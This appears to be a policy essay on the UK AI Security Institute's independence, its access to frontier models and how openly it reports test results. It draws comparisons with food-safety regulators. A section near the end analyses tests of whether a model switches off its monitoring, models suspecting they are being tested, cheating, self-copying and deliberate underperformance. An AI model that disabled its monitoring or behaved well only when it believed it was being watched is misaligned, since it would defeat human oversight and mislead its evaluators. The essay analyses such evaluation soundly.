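AISI declines to mandate anything and so leaves binding decisions to others, as EFSA does. But recommending the controls that developers most urgently need goes beyond assessing risk, because it requires AISI to judge how much risk is too much. EFSA can usually leave that judgment to the Commission, which has to make a decision once it receives an opinion. No British minister has to decide anything when AISI publishes its advice. If the advice gradually became best practice and then a formal standard, AISI and the companies could end up setting Britain's limit on acceptable risk without any elected official having chosen it.

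For now, the companies mostly set the limits themselves. The UK government encouraged this in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies typically name abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, that would require stronger safeguards. Each company chooses its own thresholds and usually judges for itself whether a model has reached them. This is like letting a food manufacturer decide how much of a contaminant its customers can tolerate and then test its own products for it.

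There was a reasonable case for letting AI developers set their own risk thresholds in 2023, when governments had few people who understood the technology and a published threshold was better than none. Legislators have since taken over a small part of the task. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it lets developers decide what probability of such an incident is acceptable. Nationally, the White House and several leading companies have made a voluntary agreement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, described the agreement as a path towards self-regulation and considered it in many ways a positive step.

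In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified. Ministers could start to fill that gap without turning AISI into a regulator by publishing how much added risk they would tolerate for a few of the worst harms, what AISI should compare a new model with, and who has to prove what when the evidence is unclear. AISI would then report its results against those limits, and a company whose model exceeded one would have to explain why, even before Parliament made the limits binding.

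Ministers have reasons to hesitate before setting a tolerable level of risk. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) explained to MPs that scientists still disagree about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are, so any number chosen today could look foolish in a year. A minister who named a tolerable risk of a biological attack would also face hostile headlines. But developers have to make the same choice, with the same poor evidence, every time they release a model.

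The committee also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. If AISI measured a success rate of 18% and the developer's own test found 11%, the developer would decide which figure to believe and whether either was too high.

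## Independence from the companies being tested

If AISI and a developer measured different success rates, people would want to know whether AISI had any reason to please the developer. AISI doesn't charge the companies whose models it tests, whereas credit rating agencies before 2008 charged the companies whose securities they rated. But some of AISI's staff used to work for developers and may do so again. AISI also learns much about models from their developers, and it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Each of these ties could bias its findings even if everyone involved is honest.

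### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body meant to control an industry comes to serve the industry's interests instead. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. The legal scholar James Kwak later described a subtler form, "cultural capture", which can happen without bribes or job offers. Officials adopt an industry's view of the world because they admire its people, mix with them or identify with them.

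*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee report, called the risk of regulatory capture in AI "real and growing", as SCL reported, and asked for better safeguards in government against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". Capture can be inadvertent because people can be biased without knowing it. In experiments published in 2010, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to estimate the value of a company. Those who played the seller's auditor gave higher figures than those who played the buyer's, even in private estimates that the researchers paid them to get right, so they apparently believed their own biased figures.

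Testing an AI model involves many judgements that could be biased in this way. When a model does something alarming, for example, a tester has to decide whether the fault lies in the model or in the test. A tester who owns shares in the developer, or hopes to work there, has a reason to blame the test. Even a tester with no such interest may depend on the developer's engineers to learn how a model works, pick up their ideas about which dangers are realistic, and so never run a test that the engineers consider pointless.

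If an institute needs developers' consent to test their models, its results can mislead the public even if every test is perfect, because developers choose which models it sees. Suppose developers build 20 models in a year and four have a serious weakness. They submit all 16 sound models but only two of the weak ones. The institute would correctly report serious weaknesses in two of the 18 models it tested, or 11%, when the true figure was 20%.

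### EFSA and the food industry

EFSA has dealt with conflicts of interest for much longer than AISI has existed, and at first it handled them badly. In 2008 the head of its unit on genetically modified organisms, Suzy Renckens, left and within about two months started a job at Syngenta, which sold GM seed. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, later criticised EFSA for failing to examine the move properly.

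The chair of EFSA's board, the food scientist Diána Bánáti, caused a bigger dispute. In 2010 José Bové, a member of the European Parliament, drew attention to her seat on the board of ILSI Europe, a research organisation funded mainly by food companies. She gave up that seat, and EFSA's board re-elected her as chair. In May 2012 she agreed to become ILSI Europe's executive director. EFSA told her she could not hold both positions, and she resigned from EFSA. That week the European Parliament postponed its approval of EFSA's accounts, partly because of concerns about conflicts of interest.

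EFSA's board oversees its budget and management but does not write its scientific opinions, and nobody showed that Bánáti, the board's chair, had influenced one. Her move to an industry-funded body still damaged public trust in EFSA, because most people could easily understand it even though they could not judge the agency's toxicology.

In October 2012 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU bodies spend and manage their money, reported on conflicts of interest at four agencies, covering food, medicines, chemicals and aviation. It concluded that none of them managed conflicts adequately, though the food agency, EFSA, and the medicines agency had the most developed policies. EFSA replied that it had tightened its rules since the auditors examined them.

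EFSA's experts must now declare their interests every year. EFSA publishes the declarations, and its staff compare them with the subjects each panel covers. Since 2017, a scientist who has worked for or advised a company in a panel's field has generally had to wait two years before joining that panel. Experts also cannot get more than a quarter of their research funding in EFSA's fields from private companies.

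These rules make it harder to find experts. Universities and the EU's own research programmes encourage scientists to work with companies, so the rules can exclude people at the height of their careers. Someone who has helped to develop a food additive may also know its risks better than anyone. In 2018 the European Commission reported that EFSA had difficulty attracting panel members and that about two-thirds of them came from six countries.

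Critics deny that a shortage of experts justifies leniency. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 59% of EFSA's experts had financial ties to industry in 2013 and that 46% still did in 2017. EFSA disputed the group's definition of a conflict of interest, and some of the ties were remote. The critics also proposed addressing the shortage by paying experts and their employers properly. The Commission itself had blamed the shortage partly on poor compensation and the lack of career rewards for serving on a panel.

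An agency can also use the knowledge of experts with conflicts of interest without giving them a vote. The International Agency for Research on Cancer lets these experts, whom it calls "invited specialists", answer questions at its meetings, but they cannot draft its conclusions or take part in the final evaluation. This seems a good answer to most of the problem of relying on conflicted experts. It works less well in a field so small that nearly everyone competent has a conflict, because too few people may be left to vote.

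### From developer to tester and back

AI safety is closer to being such a field than food science is. AISI hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, who both had unusually relevant experience. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested in Anthropic before he took charge of the taskforce that became AISI, and the government said in 2023 that it had agreed measures with him to manage conflicts of interest. An institute that refused to hire anyone from a leading developer would avoid these problems but understand the models less well.

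Shares are probably a more serious concern than loyalty to a former employer. Developers pay their researchers partly in shares, which may be worth far more than a civil servant's salary. If a new recruit to AISI still held £2 million of shares in a former employer, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the recruit £200,000, more than a year's pay at the top of AISI's ordinary scale. AISI couldn't reasonably ask the public to trust that person's judgement of the company's next model, so the recruit should either sell the shares or work on other companies' models.

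Research on people who later leave for industry is mixed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts rated their future employers more favorably than other agencies did. But a study led by Ed deHaan found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms defending companies against it had generally been tougher while at the commission. They may have wanted to show future employers how good they were.

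The prospect of a job at an AI developer might do little harm to technical testing, because finding a clever way past a model's safeguards advertises a tester's skill, and developers hire people who can do it. But deciding that a model is too dangerous to release may be less good for a tester's career, so the same prospect might make staff more cautious about advice that could cost developers money.

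British civil service rules let the government make people, mainly those who have held senior posts, wait up to two years before taking certain jobs. Applying this to every AISI engineer would be a mistake, because few talented young researchers would accept a low salary followed by two years away from the companies doing the most advanced work. A long wait makes more sense for directors, who decide what to test and publish. AISI could bar everyone else from working on a former employer's models for a year or two, and take them off a company's models as soon as they start discussing a job there.

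### The chair of ARIA

The most prominent British dispute of this kind involved the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), not AISI. ARIA is a separate public body that funds ambitious scientific research, and it does not test AI models for the government. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit and later advised the prime minister on AI. On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic, and he planned to remain ARIA's chair.

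Officials had known about Clifford's plans since 31 July, according to a letter to MPs from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). They decided he could do both jobs if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. The department's most senior official agreed to these terms in August.

Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, disagreed. In her letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, she called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and said that holding both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She also asked whether any conflict would be too large to manage by leaving the room. Clifford resigned two days later, by which time the safeguards had lasted five days (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). He said that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

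The minister let Clifford stay on stricter terms until 6 November so that ARIA could find a successor. During those two months, ARIA could make no new partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was applying the rules. McDonald also asked officials to look at how the department could handle conflicts of interest better.

Nothing suggests that Clifford misused his position. But so much of ARIA's work involved AI that he could hardly have done his job if he had withdrawn from every decision that could affect Anthropic, and withdrawing from only a few would have been a weak safeguard. EFSA had recognised in 2012 that some pairs of jobs are incompatible, but British officials spent August 2026 trying to make such a pair work. The public also learned of the arrangement only when Clifford announced his move, so the government had to defend its safeguards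 to people who had already formed an opinion.

Like Clifford, Sunak joined Anthropic after working on British AI policy. He had founded AISI, and in October 2025 he became an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, on terms that restricted lobbying. Neither man was working for AISI when he joined Anthropic. But someone who had read about both moves might reasonably wonder how independent the government is from the company, and few people will know which public body tests models and which funds research.

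Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to work with ARIA on large research projects, such as developing ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. AISI would help choose the priorities and lend its technical staff. This may be a good use of both organisations, but a conflict of interest at ARIA would then affect AISI too.

### Agreements with developers

Governments depend on developers for more than access to models. The February 2025 announcement that renamed AISI included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. That July, OpenAI signed an agreement with the government that covered security research with AISI and possible investment in British data centres. In December Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with AISI for joint research. A minister who wanted a company's investment could therefore have reason to regret a harsh test result,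 even if AISI's researchers did not.

Developers have also given money to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI runs for outside research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic was an early supporter, and OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million in 2026. The money goes to outside researchers, not AISI's testers, so it probably has little effect on test results. But the contributions make it harder for AISI to say without qualification that it takes no money from the companies it tests.

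American agreements are similar. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the US institute access to major models before and after release and to do joint research on evaluation. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the institute's successor, CAISI, in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the Trump administration's priorities. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

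Joint research helps testers because developers know how they trained a model and can supply a version without its safeguards, which lets testers measure what it could do if someone removed them. Outsiders with only the public version would probably miss some dangers. But testers who work with a developer may absorb its assumptions, and the best protection is to include some people who do not share them. AISI could give a second team the same model without the developer's briefing, or ask biologists and network defenders with no ties to AI companies to design some of the tests.

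The terms of an agreement can do more harm than the collaboration itself. METR, a non-profit evaluator, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR deserves credit for this disclosure, which let readers take the company's approval into account. Readers could not assess the terms of the voluntary review that the White House arranged with leading developers in 2026. Only the participating companies would see the details of the review framework, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

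A developer should be able to ask an institute to remove trade secrets or a dangerous recipe from a report, but it should not be able to change a conclusion or delay publication indefinitely. AISI could publish a standard agreement with these terms and name any company that insisted on different ones.

### How AISI lost access in September 2026

Voluntary access was unreliable even before the White House became involved. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley in 2023 to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly wrote that by May 2024, MPs were worried by reports that AISI could not get access to some of them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the promise by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had, according to Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*. The Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developer that refused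 access.

Access then improved, and AISI tested several of the most important models before release. In early September 2026, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access.

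On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage CAISI.

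A senior American official gave two reasons. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The first reason is sensible, since a model that finds security flaws could expose weaknesses in government networks. But it would justify only a short delay, and an even shorter one for a close ally that was itself trying to find and fix the flaws. The second reason would let the US government exclude AISI whenever it liked.

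On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days usually cited are the time between the two newspaper reports, but AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, more than a month before the reversal.

AISI could test Opus 5.5 only after it went on sale, too late to help fix any weakness before release. Mythos 5.1 had no public version, so AISI could not test it at all. This is a worrying precedent because developers are most likely to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, which are the ones AISI most needs to examine.

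A longer exclusion would quickly make AISI's knowledge out of date. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, after a year without access to the best models, AISI would be familiar only with models that could complete tasks about a fifth as long as the newest ones could.

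The episode also affects how people should read AISI's favourable results. AISI published critical findings about Anthropic and OpenAI both before and after it lost access, which is evidence that it does not simply flatter them. The White House, not an angry developer, seems to have caused the interruption. But AISI's staff now know how suddenly they can lose access, so they may worry more about keeping a company's goodwill when deciding whether to publish an embarrassing result before the company has fixed the weakness. Outsiders will not be able to tell whether they did.

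AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had not received Anthropic's model. AISI should disclose its access routinely. For every major release, it could publish whether it had access, when it received the model, which version it tested and what conditions the developer set. This would need no new law, and it would let readers distinguish a model that AISI had tested and found safe enough from one it had never received. AISI might hesitate to name a company it depends on, but if Parliament required the list, reporting that a model was not provided would not look like AISI was singling out the company.

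### The Commons report on AI safety

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps. The second is the lack of legal powers for model access, and the third is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release. It thought the country might need several measures at once, including targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety.

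A right to demand a model ensures that an institute can examine it, while independent verification means that someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims, such as a claim that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with a weapon. AISI already does some of this verification, but it could not check every claim by every company, so the government would probably need private auditors as well.

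An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who pays such auditors. Industrial plants there had to hire private firms to check their pollution, and the firms often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a trial with 473 plants and changed the rules for half of those that had to be audited. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

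The same reforms would suit AI testing, although measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than judging an AI model, and some of the original auditors were plainly dishonest rather than unconsciously biased. Developers could pay into a fund, a public body could choose the auditor, and AISI could repeat a sample of the tests. This would be much better than letting each developer choose its favorite evaluator, as banks once chose a rating agency.

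The government has not yet published its formal response to the committee, which is due in January 2027 under the usual two-month deadline. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI". Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, published the exchange and wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that Burnham had taken up many of the principles in the committee's report. Byrne has an obvious interest in thinking so, and supporting principles does not commit the government to legislating. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had also called for new AI legislation in September, mainly because of discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI.

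### Whether the law should compel access

A legal right to test models would remove much of the pressure on AISI to stay on good terms with developers. It would also stop a careless company from gaining an advantage over competitors that cooperate. At present a developer can refuse testing at very little risk and avoid the delay and bad publicity that submitting its model might bring.

The main argument against compulsion is that AISI might get less from unwilling companies. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to make engineers explain how to get the best performance from it or warn AISI about an odd result they don't yet understand. Lawyers would start reviewing every conversation. Developers now treat AISI partly as a free team of experts who attack their models, and they might behave differently towards a body that could punish them.

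If AISI had legal power over companies, it would lose some of their voluntary cooperation, though probably less than one might expect. Airlines and drug companies cooperate closely with regulators that can shut down their operations or reject their products, because they will need those regulators' approval again. Britain could also keep the voluntary system and use a legal power only when a company refused to cooperate. Companies would then have a reason to cooperate before AISI used the power.

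Jurisdiction is a harder problem because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee acknowledged that they are outside Britain's legal reach. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a British law that could be enforced only against DeepMind would burden the developer most willing to stay in Britain. For the others, Parliament could make access a condition of selling models to British customers. The EU already has powers of this kind and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but it offers a much larger market than Britain.

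A company might keep a product out of Britain. In 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users instead. American officials objected, and that August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had dropped the demand. Reports later described a narrower order covering British users. Parliament could expect similar resistance over frontier models, and the consequences would be worse if British hospitals and businesses came to depend on them.

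British law would also be of little use if American law forbade a developer to comply, because the developer would almost certainly obey American law. The September request was voluntary, but the Commerce Department's June order cutting off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models was mandatory. By July the administration was telling Anthropic and OpenAI which companies could use their new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

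Britain and the United States have resolved a similar conflict before. American law used to stop US technology companies from giving British police the contents of customers' messages, even when the police had a British warrant. The two governments signed an agreement in 2019 that removed this obstacle for serious crimes, and it took effect in 2022. A similar agreement could let AISI test American models within a fixed number of days, under strict security rules, and give CAISI the same right over models built in Britain. Both governments would have to approve it, and a future president could withdraw, but AISI would at least be entitled to notice and reasons instead of learning that a model had gone to other testers.

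Neither an agreement with Washington nor a British law would give AISI early access to Chinese models. Many Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download, so AISI can test those without permission, but only after release. AISI can easily stay independent of these developers, but if it finds a serious weakness, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

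## Openness about evidence, uncertainty and advice

AISI can warn people about a model they have already downloaded, even though it cannot recall it. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The institutes found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop hacking tools or carry out cyber-attacks. A business considering Kimi K3 could act on this warning without knowing much about the people who wrote it.

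Other readers would need more. A rival laboratory checking the finding would need the data and methods, including which tasks the testers set and how often they repeated them. A hospital manager deciding how much to rely on it would need to know the testers' reasoning and how sure they were. Anyone who suspected the testers of ignoring a colleague who disagreed would want a record of their meetings and disagreements. Voters who wondered whether ministers had acted on a warning would need to see the advice the ministers received.

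A public body can be open about its evidence, uncertainty or advice while keeping the other two closed. In 1989 the British government published the Southwood working party's conclusions on BSE in full, but nobody outside the panel knew that its members had decided against recommending a wider ban because they thought the agriculture ministry (MAFF) would refuse it.

### Advisory committees after BSE

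The BSE Inquiry concluded that governments could earn trust only by being open, and that "the public should be trusted to respond rationally to openness". In March 1997, the government's chief scientific adviser, Robert May, had already told departments to publish the scientific advice behind their policies unless they had good reason not to. A code of practice for scientific advisory committees followed in December 2001. Under it, committees were to publish their agendas, minutes and advice, keep a register of members' interests, and explain how uncertain their conclusions were. The code also discouraged them from hiding disagreements to reach a unanimous view.

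Published minutes might have shown readers in 1989 why Southwood's panel protected only babies from eating certain cattle organs. But the members might have discussed this informally, outside the minuted meetings.

The code mostly covered what committees did, and gave less guidance on how ministers should treat the results. In 2010, after Alan Johnson dismissed David Nutt, the government adopted principles under which ministers should publicly explain their decisions, particularly those that go against scientific advice. But the principles cover only independent advisers, and AISI's staff are civil servants. AISI therefore has fewer duties of openness when it advises the prime minister on losing control of AI than a committee has when it advises on pesticide residues in food.

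### Board meetings in public

The FSA went further than the code required. Since its first year, its board has discussed and decided policy at meetings that anyone can attend, and it now streams them online. It publishes the papers beforehand, so a journalist or a farmer can read what the staff recommended and then watch the board accept or reject it.

In September 2015 the board considered restaurants that served burgers pink in the middle. These burgers are more dangerous than rare steaks because mincing spreads bacteria from the surface of the beef all the way through it. The board agreed that restaurants could keep serving them if they controlled the risk, for instance by buying meat from approved suppliers and warning customers. John Gummer had asked people to judge a burger's safety by his willingness to give it to his daughter, but this time they could read the evidence and hear how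 much risk the board would let diners take.

Public meetings can also make people more cautious about what they say. In 1993 members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that staff had kept transcripts of their discussions. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) compares the discussions before and after this change. Less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data, but they also became more inclined to conform. The researchers thought the gain from better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. British advisory committees deal with the problem by recording arguments in their minutes without naming who made them.

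A public body may be able to gain much of the legitimacy that openness brings without meeting in public. Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues (2014), in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, asked Swedes to judge fictional decisions about schools. Decision-makers who met in private and then carefully explained their reasons were seen as about as legitimate as those who met in public, unless the public discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. AISI could hardly hold an open meeting about how to make a chatbot describe a pathogen, but it could publish a reasoned account of its decision afterwards, including any serious objection from its own staff.

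### Glyphosate and the unpublished studies

The European Union's biggest dispute about openness concerned glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies had asked somewhat different questions and used different evidence. The cancer agency judged whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all, and considered commercial weedkillers as well as the pure chemical. It relied on public studies, while EFSA also used studies that manufacturers had paid for and kept confidential.

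EFSA may have been right, but outsiders could not check. More than a million people signed a petition asking the EU to ban glyphosate and to base pesticide approvals only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. Four members of the European Parliament and, separately, Anthony Tweedale had asked EFSA for the toxicity and cancer studies. EFSA withheld some of the material, partly to protect the companies' commercial interests. In March 2019 the EU's General Court overruled EFSA in both cases because farmers spray glyphosate into the environment, and under EU law the public interest in information about such emissions outweighs commercial secrecy.

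That June the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. EFSA now publishes the studies that support an application early in its assessment, without waiting for a request. A company can ask to keep certain items secret, such as a manufacturing process, but it has to show that publication would significantly harm it, and EFSA decides. Competitors may read the studies but cannot simply reuse them to get their own products approved.

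The regulation also makes companies notify EFSA of a study when they commission it, before anyone knows the result. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the EU*, Axel Mie and Christina Rudén (2023) identified 35 studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain that companies had given to American regulators. The companies had not given nine of them to the EU. Publishing every study that EFSA received would not have revealed those nine.

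Once the glyphosate studies were published, critics who had objected to their secrecy could object to particular studies, and EFSA could answer them. But more openness did not settle the argument. When the approval came up for renewal, four national regulators produced a draft assessment of about 11,000 pages, which few critics could have read in full. Member states again failed to agree, and in November 2023 the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

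### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Ministers in 1989 behaved as though the public would panic if they admitted doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested a milder version of that fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment tested ordinary readers of a real story on the BBC News website.

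People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and in its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results from the COVID-19 pandemic. Among 10,519 people in several countries, a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figure and had no effect on trust in the source. In two further studies, a verbal warning without a range reduced trust in both. Unlike a statement that the figure "could be higher or lower", a range shows readers how wrong the figure might be and suggests that somebody has worked that out.

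These were mostly statistics that nobody has to act on, and a statement about danger is a harder test. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, giving more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. People who read unfavourable facts stated plainly were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

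The study most relevant to BSE is *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022). They randomly assigned 328 British adults to read a government announcement that either presented the effectiveness of vaccines as certain or described the uncertainties. Everyone then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Those who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government, by 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). The effect on their intention to be vaccinated was the same size. An effect of this size means that a randomly chosen person from the confident group would have lost more trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time.

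Participants in this experiment saw the contradiction within one session, whereas people who ate beef in Britain waited seven years, and some of them died. The experiment is therefore evidence for the direction of the effect, but weak evidence for its size in a real crisis. It does suggest that an institute that sounds confident gains credibility now but will lose it later if the evidence changes.

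Openness still has drawbacks. Petersen's participants became less willing to accept a vaccine, and if a vaccine is good, more people die as a result. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) found that margins of error usually did no harm but visible disagreement between experts often did. An institute that published its staff's objections should expect some people to conclude that nobody knows anything. It could reduce the damage by explaining what the dissenters accept, since two testers who disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist may well agree on every measurement.

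Lower acceptance is not always harmful, either. If AISI reports that a chatbot's safeguards are weak and a bank therefore decides not to use the chatbot, the report has been useful. AISI should worry about openness that makes people avoid sound products or ignore good advice, though it will not always be able to tell whether lower acceptance is justified.

### Sixty clean runs

The hardest result to describe honestly is a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose an institute gives a model 60 chances to switch off the software that monitors it, and it never does. If the true chance of this behaviour on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, then:

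chance of 60 clean runs = (1 − p)^60

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, a statistician sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

At 95% confidence, the model could still switch off its monitoring in up to about 4.9% of runs. A model that did so in 1% of runs would have a 55% chance of passing the whole test, but it would switch off its monitoring about 100 times a day if users gave it 10,000 similar tasks daily. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

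The runs may not be independent. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute generally repeated each task ten times for each model, which is a sensible way to measure consistency, but it means that 60 runs might cover only six different tasks. If a model always behaved the same way on a given task, the test would provide only six independent observations, and the upper limit would rise from 4.9% to 39%. For real models, the limit is somewhere between those two figures.

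The model might also behave well because it realises that it is being tested. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected this in 85% of runs. At that rate, the model would not suspect a test in only nine of 60 runs, and nine clean runs are consistent with a true misbehaviour rate of up to 28%. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, so 28% is a pessimistic figure. But we can't tell from the calculation that produced 4.9% how much too optimistic that figure is.

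A press officer might summarise the result like this:

> "Government testers found no dangerous behaviour in the model, which is safe to use."

The first half is true, and it resembles MAFF's statement in 1989 that there was no evidence BSE could infect people. The second half does not follow from it. An accurate version would be:

> "In 60 attempts, the model never switched off its monitoring. It could still do so up to once in every 20 attempts, or more often when it does not suspect a test."

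That is about twice as long, and some newspapers would cut it. But the limit is in the same sentence as the result, so an editor would have to remove it deliberately. MacGregor's caveat about BSE was separate and easy to leave out.

### What AISI publishes

AISI's public reports are better than most official writing about risk. The *Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends across more than 30 advanced systems. It includes error bars on many of its charts and gives the scores of the human experts AISI compared with the models. The experts averaged only 38% on one set of biology questions, which is useful context for the finding that models beat them. AISI also warned that its results might underestimate what models can do and that readers should not treat the report as a forecast.

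The report is much less open about individual companies. AISI combined its results and said that it did not intend to compare particular models or developers. It found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released six months earlier, but the report does not name either. AISI has good reason to be cautious about naming models, since a list of the weakest safeguards would also help criminals and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, AISI depends on developers' goodwill. But the public learns only the general trend, which does not help a hospital, for example, choose between chatbots.

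AISI does name models in other work. It published the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat, and its website reports that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI has no obvious public rule for when it will name a model. Without one, readers may wonder whether companies that cooperate get gentler treatment.

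In the report's summary, AISI wrote that there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or deliberately doing badly on tests. The word "yet" is helpful, and AISI reported elsewhere in the summary that models could do both to some extent when told to. But AISI should have added the number of runs, which would have taken half a line, because the sentence doesn't show how hard anyone had looked and most readers will see only the summary.

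### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's letter to Andy Burnham made public the kind of advice that officials usually give a prime minister in private. In four pages, de Zoete and Burnikell told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that they were highly uncertain about this.

The letter gave evidence as well as a conclusion. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the letter's figures on hacking. The length of task that models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and models released since then were improving faster still. AISI had described eight months as an upper estimate in the *Trends Report*, so the new figure did not contradict the earlier one. By publishing the change, AISI avoided MAFF's mistake of repeating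 an old judgement after the numbers had changed.

Other evidence in the letter came from the companies. Faisal reports that Anthropic said AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. This is a very large increase if both figures measure the same thing. Outsiders cannot tell how Anthropic decided that AI had "led" a piece of work, so it would help if AISI said whether it had checked.

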